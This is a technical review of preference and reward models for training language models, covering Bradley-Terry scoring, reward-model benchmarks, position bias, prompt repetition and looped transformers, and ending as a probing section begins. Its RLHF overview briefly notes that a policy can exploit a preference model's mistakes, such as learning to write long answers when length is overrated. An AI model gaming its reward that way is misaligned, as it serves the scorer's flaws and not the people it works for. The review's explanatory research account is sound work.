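# Repeated Passes and Staged Reasoning in Preference Models

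## How preference models judge and how their judgments are scored

A preference model predicts which of two or more AI responses people would prefer. Developers use preference models to train language models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to compare one system with another. Most preference models are themselves language models, adapted for this task. They make mistakes, and some proposed remedies have the model do more work before its final judgment, by reading the text again, running its layers more times, writing out its reasoning, or judging more than once.

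Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply to an arbitrary question, but a person who sees two replies can usually say which is better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, write that training from human feedback is popular because it avoids the need to specify a reward explicitly. Training produces far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a preference model to predict them. They then use the model's predictions in place of human judgments.

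The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses so that it follows instructions. Next, they sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to mark the better response in each pair, and train a preference model on the results. Finally, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses to prompts, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to get higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the preference model's mistakes. For example, if the preference model overrates long answers, the policy will tend to learn to write them.

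### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a number r, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same answer, so a single score means little by itself.

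Training uses pairs in which a labeler chose one response and rejected the other. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B. Lowering the average loss raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, and the pairs the model gets most wrong have the strongest effect.

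### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model implements the formula directly. Developers take a language model and add a layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. The model reads the prompt and one response and produces the score in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through its layers. It scores each response separately, and subtracting one score from the other gives the comparison.

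A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to write. It typically reads the prompt together with both responses and states its preference as text. Mahan and colleagues built two versions. One immediately outputs a token (a word or piece of a word) that names the winner, and the probabilities of the two possible tokens serve as the preference. The other writes out its reasoning before naming the winner, which requires another forward pass for every token it writes. Researchers also prompt ordinary language models, with no special training, to compare responses. A language model used to compare responses is called a judge, whether or not it was trained for the task, and its final choice or score is called the verdict.

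### Why more computation might help

One reason to expect repeated passes or staged reasoning to help is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A model with 32 layers applies 32 rounds of processing to each token, whether it is judging which of two greetings sounds friendlier or which of two proofs contains a sign error. A longer input gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add rounds. If checking an answer takes more successive steps than the layers allow, the model cannot complete the check in a single pass, and its judgment may depend on cues such as tone or length instead.

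Some evidence suggests that judging answers to hard problems is difficult, even when the judge is given the candidate answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a model could solve a set of difficult problems with how often it could pick the correct one of two solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the problems and picked the correct solution 56.57% of the time. The two rates were further apart in coding, where it solved 73.81% and judged 59.52% correctly, and in mathematics, where it solved 58.93% and judged 75.00% correctly.

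The other reason is reading order. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. A judge that reads response A and then response B therefore processes all of A before any of B. Suppose B includes a unit conversion that A skipped. By the time the model reaches the conversion, its internal representation of A is already fixed. The model gives its verdict at the end of the input, where it can draw on both responses, but its representation of A was still computed without B. How much this matters is an empirical question. Scalar reward models have a milder version of the problem, since they process the prompt before the response.

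Several methods address these two limits. Rereading repeats the text in the input, so that a second copy of A comes after B. Looping applies the same layers several times to each token, which adds processing without adding parameters. Written reasoning addresses both limits, because every written token gets its own forward pass and comes after both responses. A judge can also work in stages, for example by giving a first verdict and then revising it, or it can judge several times and take a vote. Voting averages out random variation between verdicts but doesn't correct an error that every run repeats.

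### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers usually test these methods by static accuracy, the share of comparisons that a preference model gets right on a fixed test set, although higher static accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. The five test sets that matter most here differ mainly in where their labels come from. Some labels record which of two responses a person liked more, while others record whether code passed its tests or a final answer matched a known solution.

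RewardBench, the test set of Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), each with one chosen and one rejected response. A scalar model wins a comparison if it gives the chosen response the higher score, so random guessing scores 50%. In the coding part of Reasoning, the chosen program works and the rejected one has a bug. In many Chat pairs, the chosen response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, with a manual check afterwards. Lambert and colleagues warn that formatting in the reasoning data may reveal which response is correct, since the mathematics pairs set reference solutions against faulty model-written ones. By 2024 the best models scored about 97% on Reasoning, and Tan and colleagues suspect that some had trained on overlapping data. Either way, scores that high leave little room for extra computation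 to show a gain.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower. Most of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Outside one special subset, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers chance to 25%. The labels lean heavily toward correctness, but the methods behind them vary:

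- **Factuality:** two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate.
- **Precise instruction following:** a program checks constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Math:** a majority vote among model answers set the key, and people then verified every item.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applied written rubrics for when a model should refuse, and people verified every item.
- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so the label follows from the construction.

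The Ties subset has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well on it if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The 25% chance level does not apply to this subset.

A different kind of tie occurs when a judge rates each response separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that judges often give several responses the same rating. If the correct response ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie, so a judge that rates every response 7 scores exactly at chance. They also tried asking judges to pick the best of the four responses directly, and reported whichever method worked better for each model.

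The final score is a plain average over the six subsets, so the 160 instruction-following prompts carry as much weight as the 495 Focus prompts. In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with only eight billion parameters, had the highest average at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored higher on math, 89.8% to 77.6%. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops Ties, which leaves 1,763 cases, and sets aside another 500 to develop its method.

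*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how much style sways reward models. In one example, a scalar reward model scored responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct response, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Accuracy counts the first comparison as a full win, though under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means a probability of only 0.5025 that the correct response is preferred.

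RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modeling. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match. Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, and easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response does. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model overall in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard, where it fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. Unit tests supply the labels for code, and answer keys supply those for mathematics. Human annotators checked the facts in the chat section. For safety, the label depends on whether the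 model should have refused.

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to use pairs of answers that differ mainly in correctness. They sampled several answers to each hard question from GPT-4o, kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, and paired one of each. Because the same model wrote both answers, style reveals little about which is correct. Length doesn't help either, since correct and incorrect responses average 562 and 561 tokens. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge.

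The fifth test set, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), measures human preference and correctness separately. For preference, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. The accuracy figure excludes ties. For correctness, they drew on five existing benchmarks with automatic checks, sampled 32 responses per prompt, and paired right responses with wrong ones. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% of responses were right, because a correct final answer there could be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning.

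| Test set | Size | Chance level | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | Mixed |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | 25%, except Ties | Mostly correctness |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% | Mostly correctness |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, each judged in both orders | 50% or 25%, depending on the judge | Correctness |
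| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs | 50% | Taste |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | 50% on pairs | Correctness |

### Position bias and chance

JudgeBench has two chance levels because of position bias, the tendency of a judge to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Tan and colleagues found an extreme case in Mistral-7B-v0.1-Instruct, a small open model. When asked only to name the better response, it picked the one shown first in 624 of 700 judgments. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without the bias would have picked the first response about 350 times. Scalar reward models that score each response alone cannot have this bias.

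JudgeBench uses both-order scoring to keep position bias from inflating results. The judge evaluates each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Mistral-7B-v0.1-Instruct scored 7.43% under this method.

Tan and colleagues give the random baseline as 50%. That is correct for a scalar model, or for a judge that guesses but gives the same answer both times. A judge that guesses independently each time has only a 25% chance of being right twice, so a judge that scores 50% when both judgments must be correct may be performing well above chance.

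The rule also affects comparisons between types of model. Skywork's generative judge built on Llama-3.1-8B got 53.43% of the pairs right and contradicted itself on another 18.86%. Skywork's scalar reward model on the same base scored 62.29%, about nine points higher. Half credit for each contradiction, which is what a single randomly chosen order would give on average, raises the generative judge to 62.86% and erases that lead. The strict rule has a good rationale, since a contradiction exposes a guess, but the test can't expose a scalar model's guesses.

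Small test sets add uncertainty. With 350 pairs and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about five points either way. It is about 15 points for JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs and under one point for PPE's human votes. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but a two-point gain on JudgeBench alone is weak evidence.

### Disagreement between labelers

When labels record taste, no amount of computation can bring accuracy to 100%, because people disagree. If the two responses' scores of 1.2 and 0.4 are exactly right, 69% of people prefer A. A preference model then does best by always ranking A higher, which will match 69% of the labels if each comes from one randomly chosen person. The maximum accuracy on a whole test set is the average size of the majority across pairs, so it is lower when more of the pairs are close calls.

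This ceiling is higher than the rate at which labelers agree with each other. Two people drawn at random from a population split 69 to 31 agree about 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). A model that always picks the more popular side would match a random person's label 69% of the time, more often than a second person would.

Lambert and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the ceiling for some older human-preference test sets between 60% and 70%. Their own results are broadly consistent with this. On a group of such sets scored alongside the main benchmark, none of the 20 leading open models exceeded 75.3%, while the best reached 97.3% on Reasoning. Part of that gap may exist because not every model had trained on comparisons like those in the older sets. The best result listed for PPE's human votes in October 2024 was 68.6%, from several judges combined. Frick and colleagues did not measure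 how often a second voter would have agreed with the first, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 31% a better judge could have predicted.

A method that adds nothing on taste labels may thus have reached the ceiling, and could still help where a program can check the answer. Correctness labels also have errors, though of a different kind. Tan and colleagues found that answer checkers marked some correct solutions wrong because of small formatting errors, and removed those cases. The Factuality labels in RewardBench 2 are based on agreement between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if both models make the same factual error, a judge that makes it too is scored as correct.

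## Reading the same text more than once

The simplest way to give a judge more computation is prompt repetition, which means putting the same text in its prompt twice. It needs no training and no extra output, and it targets the reading-order problem. Both-order scoring also makes a judge read everything twice, but in two separate runs, to correct position bias.

### What the second copy adds

Language models combine information across a text through attention. At each layer of a left-to-right model, a token draws on (attends to) the representations that it and the tokens before it had at the layer below. Suppose a prompt contains a question Q and two responses, A and B, and a developer pastes the whole prompt in again after itself:

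| Part of the input | Earlier parts it can attend to |
| --- | --- |
| Q | None |
| A | Q |
| B | Q, A |
| Q, second copy | Q, A, B |
| A, second copy | Q, A, B and the second Q |
| B, second copy | Everything before it |

In the earlier example of the skipped unit conversion, the unconverted number in the second copy of A can attend to the conversion in the first copy of B. The first copy of A's representations don't change, but the verdict can now also draw on a representation of A that includes information from B. Some asymmetry remains, because the second copy of B can attend to the second copy of A, but not the other way round.

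Repetition does much less to overcome the limit of a fixed number of layers. It adds computation, but in parallel with the rest. A token in the second copy at layer 10 draws on what the first copy had at layer 9, so the longest chain of successive steps in a 32-layer model is still 32. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) likens repetition to making the network deeper, but repetition doesn't lengthen this chain as looped models do.

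The order of a prompt's parts can affect a model's answer a great deal, even though the model reads all of them before answering. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about a passage and changed only the order of the parts. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first. It fell to 54.5% with the passage last, after the question and answer options, which is about what the models scored with no passage at all. Models that read in both directions, such as BERT, showed almost no gap.

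Ok and Lee also tested the mechanism by changing whether the options could attend to the passage. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they left the passage last and repeated the options after it, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. In both experiments the final token could still attend to the passage. Their explanation is that when the options can't attend to the passage, the model has to match options to evidence in one last step, using representations of the options computed without the evidence.

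### Results on question answering

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven widely used models of early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told the models to answer without reasoning. They used seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice, and they ran each of those twice, once with the question before the options and once after them, which made 70 combinations of model and test.

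A comparison counted as a win or a loss when a McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.1. The test uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. The threshold is loose, but if repetition did nothing, chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between wins and losses.

Fourteen of the 70 combinations come from two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method's usefulness. In one of them, NameIndex, the model has to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. Even if repetition won all 14 combinations, it also won at least 33 of the 56 on standard benchmarks.

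Two results support the attention explanation. On multiple-choice tests, repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question. In that order, a model that reads the prompt only once processes every option before it reads the question. Leviathan and colleagues also found that padding the prompt with periods to the length of a repeated prompt did not improve accuracy, so longer input alone was not enough.

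Most of the benefit disappeared when the models reasoned first. In 28 comparisons with step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, which already gives the model a second copy of them. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Over five text benchmarks, repeating the question added 3.1 points when the model was told to answer directly and 0.7 when it was allowed to reason. The benefit didn't shrink for a related model that takes images, where repeating the image and question together added 1.3 points with direct answers and 1.4 with reasoning allowed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that written reasoning can restate a question but can't produce a new representation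 of the image that takes the question into account.

*Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter* (Akhmedova) reports a rerun on 13 newer models with similar results, but it is a company blog post and should be read with some caution. It counts 100 significant improvements and 15 significant declines in 170 comparisons, with 13 of the declines on models that had reasoning switched on. However, it lists a two-point drop as significant, which isn't possible under the test it uses with the 100 questions per run it gives. The average gains are more informative than the counts. On NameIndex, models without reasoning gained 46.0 points and models with reasoning gained 10.4. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the changes were +0.2 and −0.7, respectively.

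### Earlier work and failed replications

Xu and colleagues tested this idea before these studies, in 2023. They gave models a question, followed by the words "Read the question again:" and the question a second time. They ran 112 experiments on 14 datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. On arithmetic, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gained 3.8 points on average when it answered directly and 2.2 when it reasoned step by step. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the experiments that used it.

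Xu and colleagues also varied the number of readings on grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then fell. They suggest that many copies can lead a model to repeat the question instead of answering it, and that such prompts differ from its training text. The best number seems to depend on the task, since Leviathan and colleagues often got substantially better results on their list tasks with three copies than with two.

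Arora, in *Just read twice*, applied repetition to recurrent language models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. If a long article about Galileo comes before the question of when he moved to Florence, such a model would have to store every fact in the article, because any of them might turn out to matter. On a second reading, the question has already appeared, and the model can store what bears on it. Across 16 pretrained models and six tasks that require finding information in a text, repeating the document and question raised scores by 11.0 points on average. The gains were uneven. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model rose from 43.9 to 59.4 on one reading-comprehension test and fell from 66.2 to 63.9 on a trivia test. Most preference models are transformers, which keep every earlier token available, so the memory argument does not carry over to them.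 (The two small transformers in Arora's results improved on nearly every task all the same.)

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found much less benefit from re-reading. They tested six models on 750 questions they had checked by hand. Only Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B improved significantly. GPT-3.5, one of the models on which Xu and colleagues had reported gains, did not.

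This is weaker evidence against re-reading than it may seem. The largest gain among the other four models was two points, and the test statistic Vaugrante and colleagues report for it implies that a gain had to reach about 3.5 points to be significant. They calculate that the original gain on OpenAI's models averaged 2.7 points, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size in any one model. They also let the models write freely before answering, and repetition helps least when models reason.

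Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question, including it one, three or five times. They tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets. The largest gain was six points, for Llama-3.1 8B answering without the passage, and no difference was statistically significant. In their main setup, all copies of the question came after the passage, so the passage could not attend to any of them. In another setup, the question came both before and after the passage, and accuracy was no better. This second result is stronger evidence against repeating text, because it suggests that letting tokens attend to text they otherwise couldn't doesn't help unless the task needs it.

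Repetition can also lower accuracy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the full prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5% but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text gave nearly the same average, 68.3%, and an MMLU score of 63.2%, slightly higher than without repetition.

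Together, the results suggest that rereading has a real effect on models that answer directly. The effect is large when a model has to find an item in a list, but usually a few points or less on standard questions. It is close to zero when the model reasons first.

### How close these tasks are to judging preferences

None of these studies tested a preference model, and no published work appears to have measured how prompt repetition affects the preference accuracy of judges or reward models.

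The multiple-choice tests come closest to a judge's task, because the model has to compare candidate answers that are already in the prompt. However, the gains were largest when the options came before the question, and smaller when the question came first, as it normally does in a judge's prompt. Multiple-choice options are also often only a few words long, while the responses in JudgeBench are far longer and contain most of what a judge needs to evaluate them. For example, a proof with a sign error is wrong regardless of the other response. In Ok and Lee's experiments, by contrast, the models often could not identify the right option without the passage.

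This suggests that repetition would help most when the evidence about a response comes after it, for example when only response B contains the step that exposes A's mistake, or when the prompt ends with a reference answer or a grading rubric. The list tasks more loosely resemble the instruction-following subset of RewardBench 2, where a judge has to check details such as whether a response avoids a certain letter. The gains on grade-school math are weaker evidence that repetition would help a judge, since solving a problem and checking two solutions are different tasks.

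A second copy has a more direct use in some reward models. The model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reads several responses in one forward pass and takes each score from that response's last token, so the score can't reflect any later responses. If the scores came from a second copy, the model would have read every response in full before scoring any of them. An ordinary scalar reward model reads a single response, so a second copy would mainly let the prompt's tokens attend to that response.

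Repetition might also do harm. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gives examples in which repeating an assertion in the prompt changed a model's answer. Repeating a judging prompt duplicates both the false and the correct claims in the responses, and nobody has measured which of these has the larger effect on the judgment.

### Both-order scoring

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges for position bias on 29 questions. The response shown first won most of the judgments on 21 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result differs significantly from an even split, and 29 questions are too few to establish that the two judges differ.

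Both-order scoring runs the judge once with A first and once with B first. Let s(A,B) be the judge's margin when A comes first, with a positive value if the first response wins. One natural choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the judge names the first response divided by the probability that it names the second. Suppose each margin is the sum of a content part c, which is A's advantage over B, and an order part o, which is the advantage of coming first. Then

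s(A,B) = o + c

s(B,A) = o − c

The sign of c flips in the second line because B is now the first response. Subtracting one line from the other removes o, and adding them removes c:

c = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

o = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

If s(A,B) = 1.6 and s(B,A) = 0.9, the judge picks whichever response comes first. It gives A a probability of 0.83 in the first run and B a probability of 0.71 in the second. The content part is (1.6 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.35 and the order part is (1.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.25. With the order part removed, the judge gives A a probability of about 0.59, but the order part is more than three times as large as the content part.

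The judge's score on this pair depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the label favors A. Under JudgeBench's rule, the judge would get no points because its two verdicts contradict each other. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has a judge compare pairs of websites, averages accuracy over the two orders, so the judge would get half a point. A rule that follows the sign of the content part would give a full point. Accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when they all used both orders.

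The last rule also changes the verdict, so it can make a judge more accurate, while averaging accuracy over the two orders only makes the measurement fairer. However, the rule needs the size of each margin. If the judge returns only the winner, each margin is +1 or −1, so two contradictory verdicts give a content part of zero and the pair becomes a tie.

The second pass can't correct an error that the judge makes in both orders. If the judge overrates long answers, or accepts the same false claim wherever it appears, the error goes into the content part. Swapping the order also gives the judge no new information about either response. Averaging two runs reduces random variation in the margins somewhat, as voting over several sampled reasoning traces does, but doesn't eliminate it.

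The formula also assumes that coming first helps both responses equally. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A has an impressive opening and gains 1.6 from coming first, while B gains only 0.9. The two margins are the same as before, so the formula still gives A a content advantage of 0.35. Any two numbers can be split into a sum and a difference, so a single pair isn't enough to test the assumption.

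A researcher could still use both-order scoring to help settle what prompt repetition does for judges, by running the same judge on the same pairs with one copy of the prompt and then with two. If reading order contributes to position bias, the second copy should shrink the order part. A gain in accuracy based on the content part alone would mean that the judge also compares the responses better.

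## Running a model's layers repeatedly

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs every token through the same layers several times before producing any output. This lengthens the chain of successive steps the model can take, which prompt repetition does not do. Researchers have tested looped models on mathematics and general knowledge, but hardly at all on human preferences.

### From input to output

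In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced Ouro, a family of open looped models. Ouro first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. It then applies its whole stack of layers, M, to the embeddings, applies M again to the result, and so on for t loops. At the end, an output layer U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

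h(0) = embed(x)

h(k) = M(h(k−1)), for k = 1, …, t

prediction after t loops = softmax(U h(t))

With t = 1, this is an ordinary language model. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so each token passes through 192 layers of processing, which takes about four times the compute of a single loop. Other designs repeat only part of the stack. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate input and output layers that run once, before and after a core that repeats.

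Looping does nothing about reading order, since the tokens of the first response can't attend to the second in any loop.

### The exit gate and the training loss

Some tokens need less processing than others, so Ouro has an exit gate. After each loop k, this small layer reads h(k) and outputs λ(k), the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop k is

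p(k) = λ(k) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(k−1))

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.10, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.25. In use, the model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold that the developer chooses. A threshold of 0.3 would stop this token after the second loop, where the total is 0.37, and a threshold of 0.5 would stop it after the third.

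During training, the model makes a prediction after every loop, and the loss for each token combines them:

loss = p(1) × loss(1) + … + p(4) × loss(4) − β × H(p)

Here loss(k) is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after k loops. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four loops are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to end up always choosing the last loop, because later loops predict better and so gain weight, which gives them more training and improves them further. The constant β sets how strongly the loss discourages this. In the example, if the four losses are 3.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.8 and β is 0.05, the weighted average is about 2.07 and the entropy term subtracts about 0.06, which gives a loss of 2.00 when calculated from the unrounded values.

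Zhu and colleagues then froze the language model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would lower the prediction loss by more than a small amount. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model reached about 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when it always ran four.

### What additional loops change

Zhu and colleagues ran trained Ouro models with one to eight loops. Training had started with eight loops but became unstable, so most of it used four. The table shows the base model's accuracy on MMLU. It also shows the accuracy of a version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science and mathematics problems.

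| Loops | MMLU, Ouro-2.6B | OlympiadBench, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 72.9% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% |

The second loop brings most of the gain, and the fourth adds about one point. Accuracy falls beyond four loops, slowly on MMLU and steeply on OlympiadBench, so a developer can't keep improving a finished judge by adding loops.

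The one-loop results overstate the benefit of looping. These models were trained to give their best answers after several loops, so their accuracy after one is a poor guide to what a model designed for a single pass could do. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) include a better baseline in *Learning from Recurrence*. They modified OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary 16-layer model, to repeat its middle four layers. They trained versions with an average of 4, 8 or 32 loops, and trained an ordinary version on the same 50 billion tokens.

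On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the ordinary version scored 44.05%. The 32-loop version scored 4.09% with one loop and 57.01% with all 32, a gain of 53 points, but its full score was only 13 points higher than the ordinary version's. The four-loop version scored 56.18%, so using eight times as many loops added less than one point.

To see which predictions the extra loops changed, Chen and colleagues also read out the four-loop version's next-token probabilities after every loop as it solved 7,473 problems. At 95.6% of about 716,000 positions, the top-ranked token was the same after all four loops. When the final choice differed from the first loop's, it was already among the first loop's top five 99.4% of the time, so later loops mostly reorder candidates that already rank highly. The solutions average about 96 tokens, so the top-ranked token changes at about four positions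 in each, and a single change can alter the rest of the solution.

Chen and colleagues call these shifts changes in "preference", by which they mean the model's own ranking of possible next tokens, not people's choices between continuations. The result suggests that looping a judge that names a winner without reasoning first might change its verdict mainly when the two options are already close. It is hard to guess how often that would happen, because a verdict is often harder to predict than most tokens in a math solution.

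Training can give a single loop some of the benefit of running several. Chen and colleagues trained the repeating layers, one loop at a time, on solutions that the four-loop version had written, without checking whether the answers were right. One-loop accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.86% to 48.52%, which closed half the gap to the original four-loop score. Four-loop accuracy also rose, to 62.70%. When the training solutions came from the same model running one loop, one-loop accuracy fell to 38.06%, so the gain depended on using the four-loop version's solutions.

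Looping seems to help models combine knowledge more than it helps them store it. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorize invented biographies, and the models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. They also trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% with one loop and 92.2% with four. A model with twelve different layers, which does as much processing as the four-loop model, scored 34.8%.

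Looping has a smaller advantage over distinct layers in language models. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 12-layer stack applied twice averaged 34.3% on math word problems, compared with 29.3% for 24 distinct layers, but the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text. If these results carry over to judging, looping should help more with the Math subset of RewardBench 2 than with Factuality, where a judge often has to know the relevant fact.

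### Attaching a reward head

Turning a looped language model into a scalar reward model takes one change. The developer replaces the output layer U with a list of weights v, called a reward head, and takes the score from the response's last token after the final loop:

r = v · h(t)

The dot means multiplying each number in h(t) by its weight and adding the results. The Bradley-Terry loss trains v and the repeated layers together. A generative reward model needs no new part, since a looped language model can already output which response is better.

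A preference model could adapt Ouro's training loss by producing a score after every loop and weighting the Bradley-Terry losses by the stopping probabilities. With early exit, however, stopping two responses after different numbers of loops can reverse the preference. Suppose response A scores 0.3 after one loop and 1.2 after four, while response B scores 0.1 and 0.4. A scores higher at both depths, but if the gate stops A after one loop and B after four, B wins by 0.4 to 0.3. The simplest solution is to give both responses the same number of loops.

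No published work appears to have trained a looped reward model on human preferences and measured its accuracy at different numbers of loops. *What Survives a Loop?* (Peng and Decker, 2026) used the kind of scoring head reward models use on a related task, choosing among five short answers to a commonsense question. Its models process the question with one answer at a time and score the last token. A softmax over the five scores then gives each answer's probability. With two answers instead of five, the training loss would be the Bradley-Terry loss.

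Peng and Decker pretrained small 12-layer models from scratch with either one loop or four, then fine-tuned them on 8,500 questions. Four loops raised test accuracy from 41.50% to 45.45% in standard models that read from left to right, and from 32.15% to 35.46% in standard models that read in both directions. Guessing would score 20%.

Each gain is about the size of the margin of error for 1,241 test questions, and each model comes from a single training run. The pattern is more convincing than either number. Peng and Decker also varied the connections between layers and the training before fine-tuning, and four loops beat one in all 16 matched comparisons, by 1.2 to 6.9 points. (The 16 are not independent, since they come from eight pretrained models.)

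Separate training makes this a fairer comparison than running one finished model at two depths. However, looping four times made pretraining the standard models take three to four times as many GPU hours. The comparison also includes no model with 48 distinct layers, so it can't show whether the same amount of computation would have helped as much without looping. Peng and Decker fine-tuned OPT-125M, an ordinary model of about the same size, in the same way. It scored 49.32%, higher than any of their left-to-right models, but it had been pretrained on far more text. The task also differs from most preference judgments because its answers are a few words long and each question has only one correct answer.

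### Human preference in Ouro's internal states

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to pick out the preferred reply from the internal representations of a looped model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Kirin kept the model itself frozen. The preference data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which a person chose one of two final replies.

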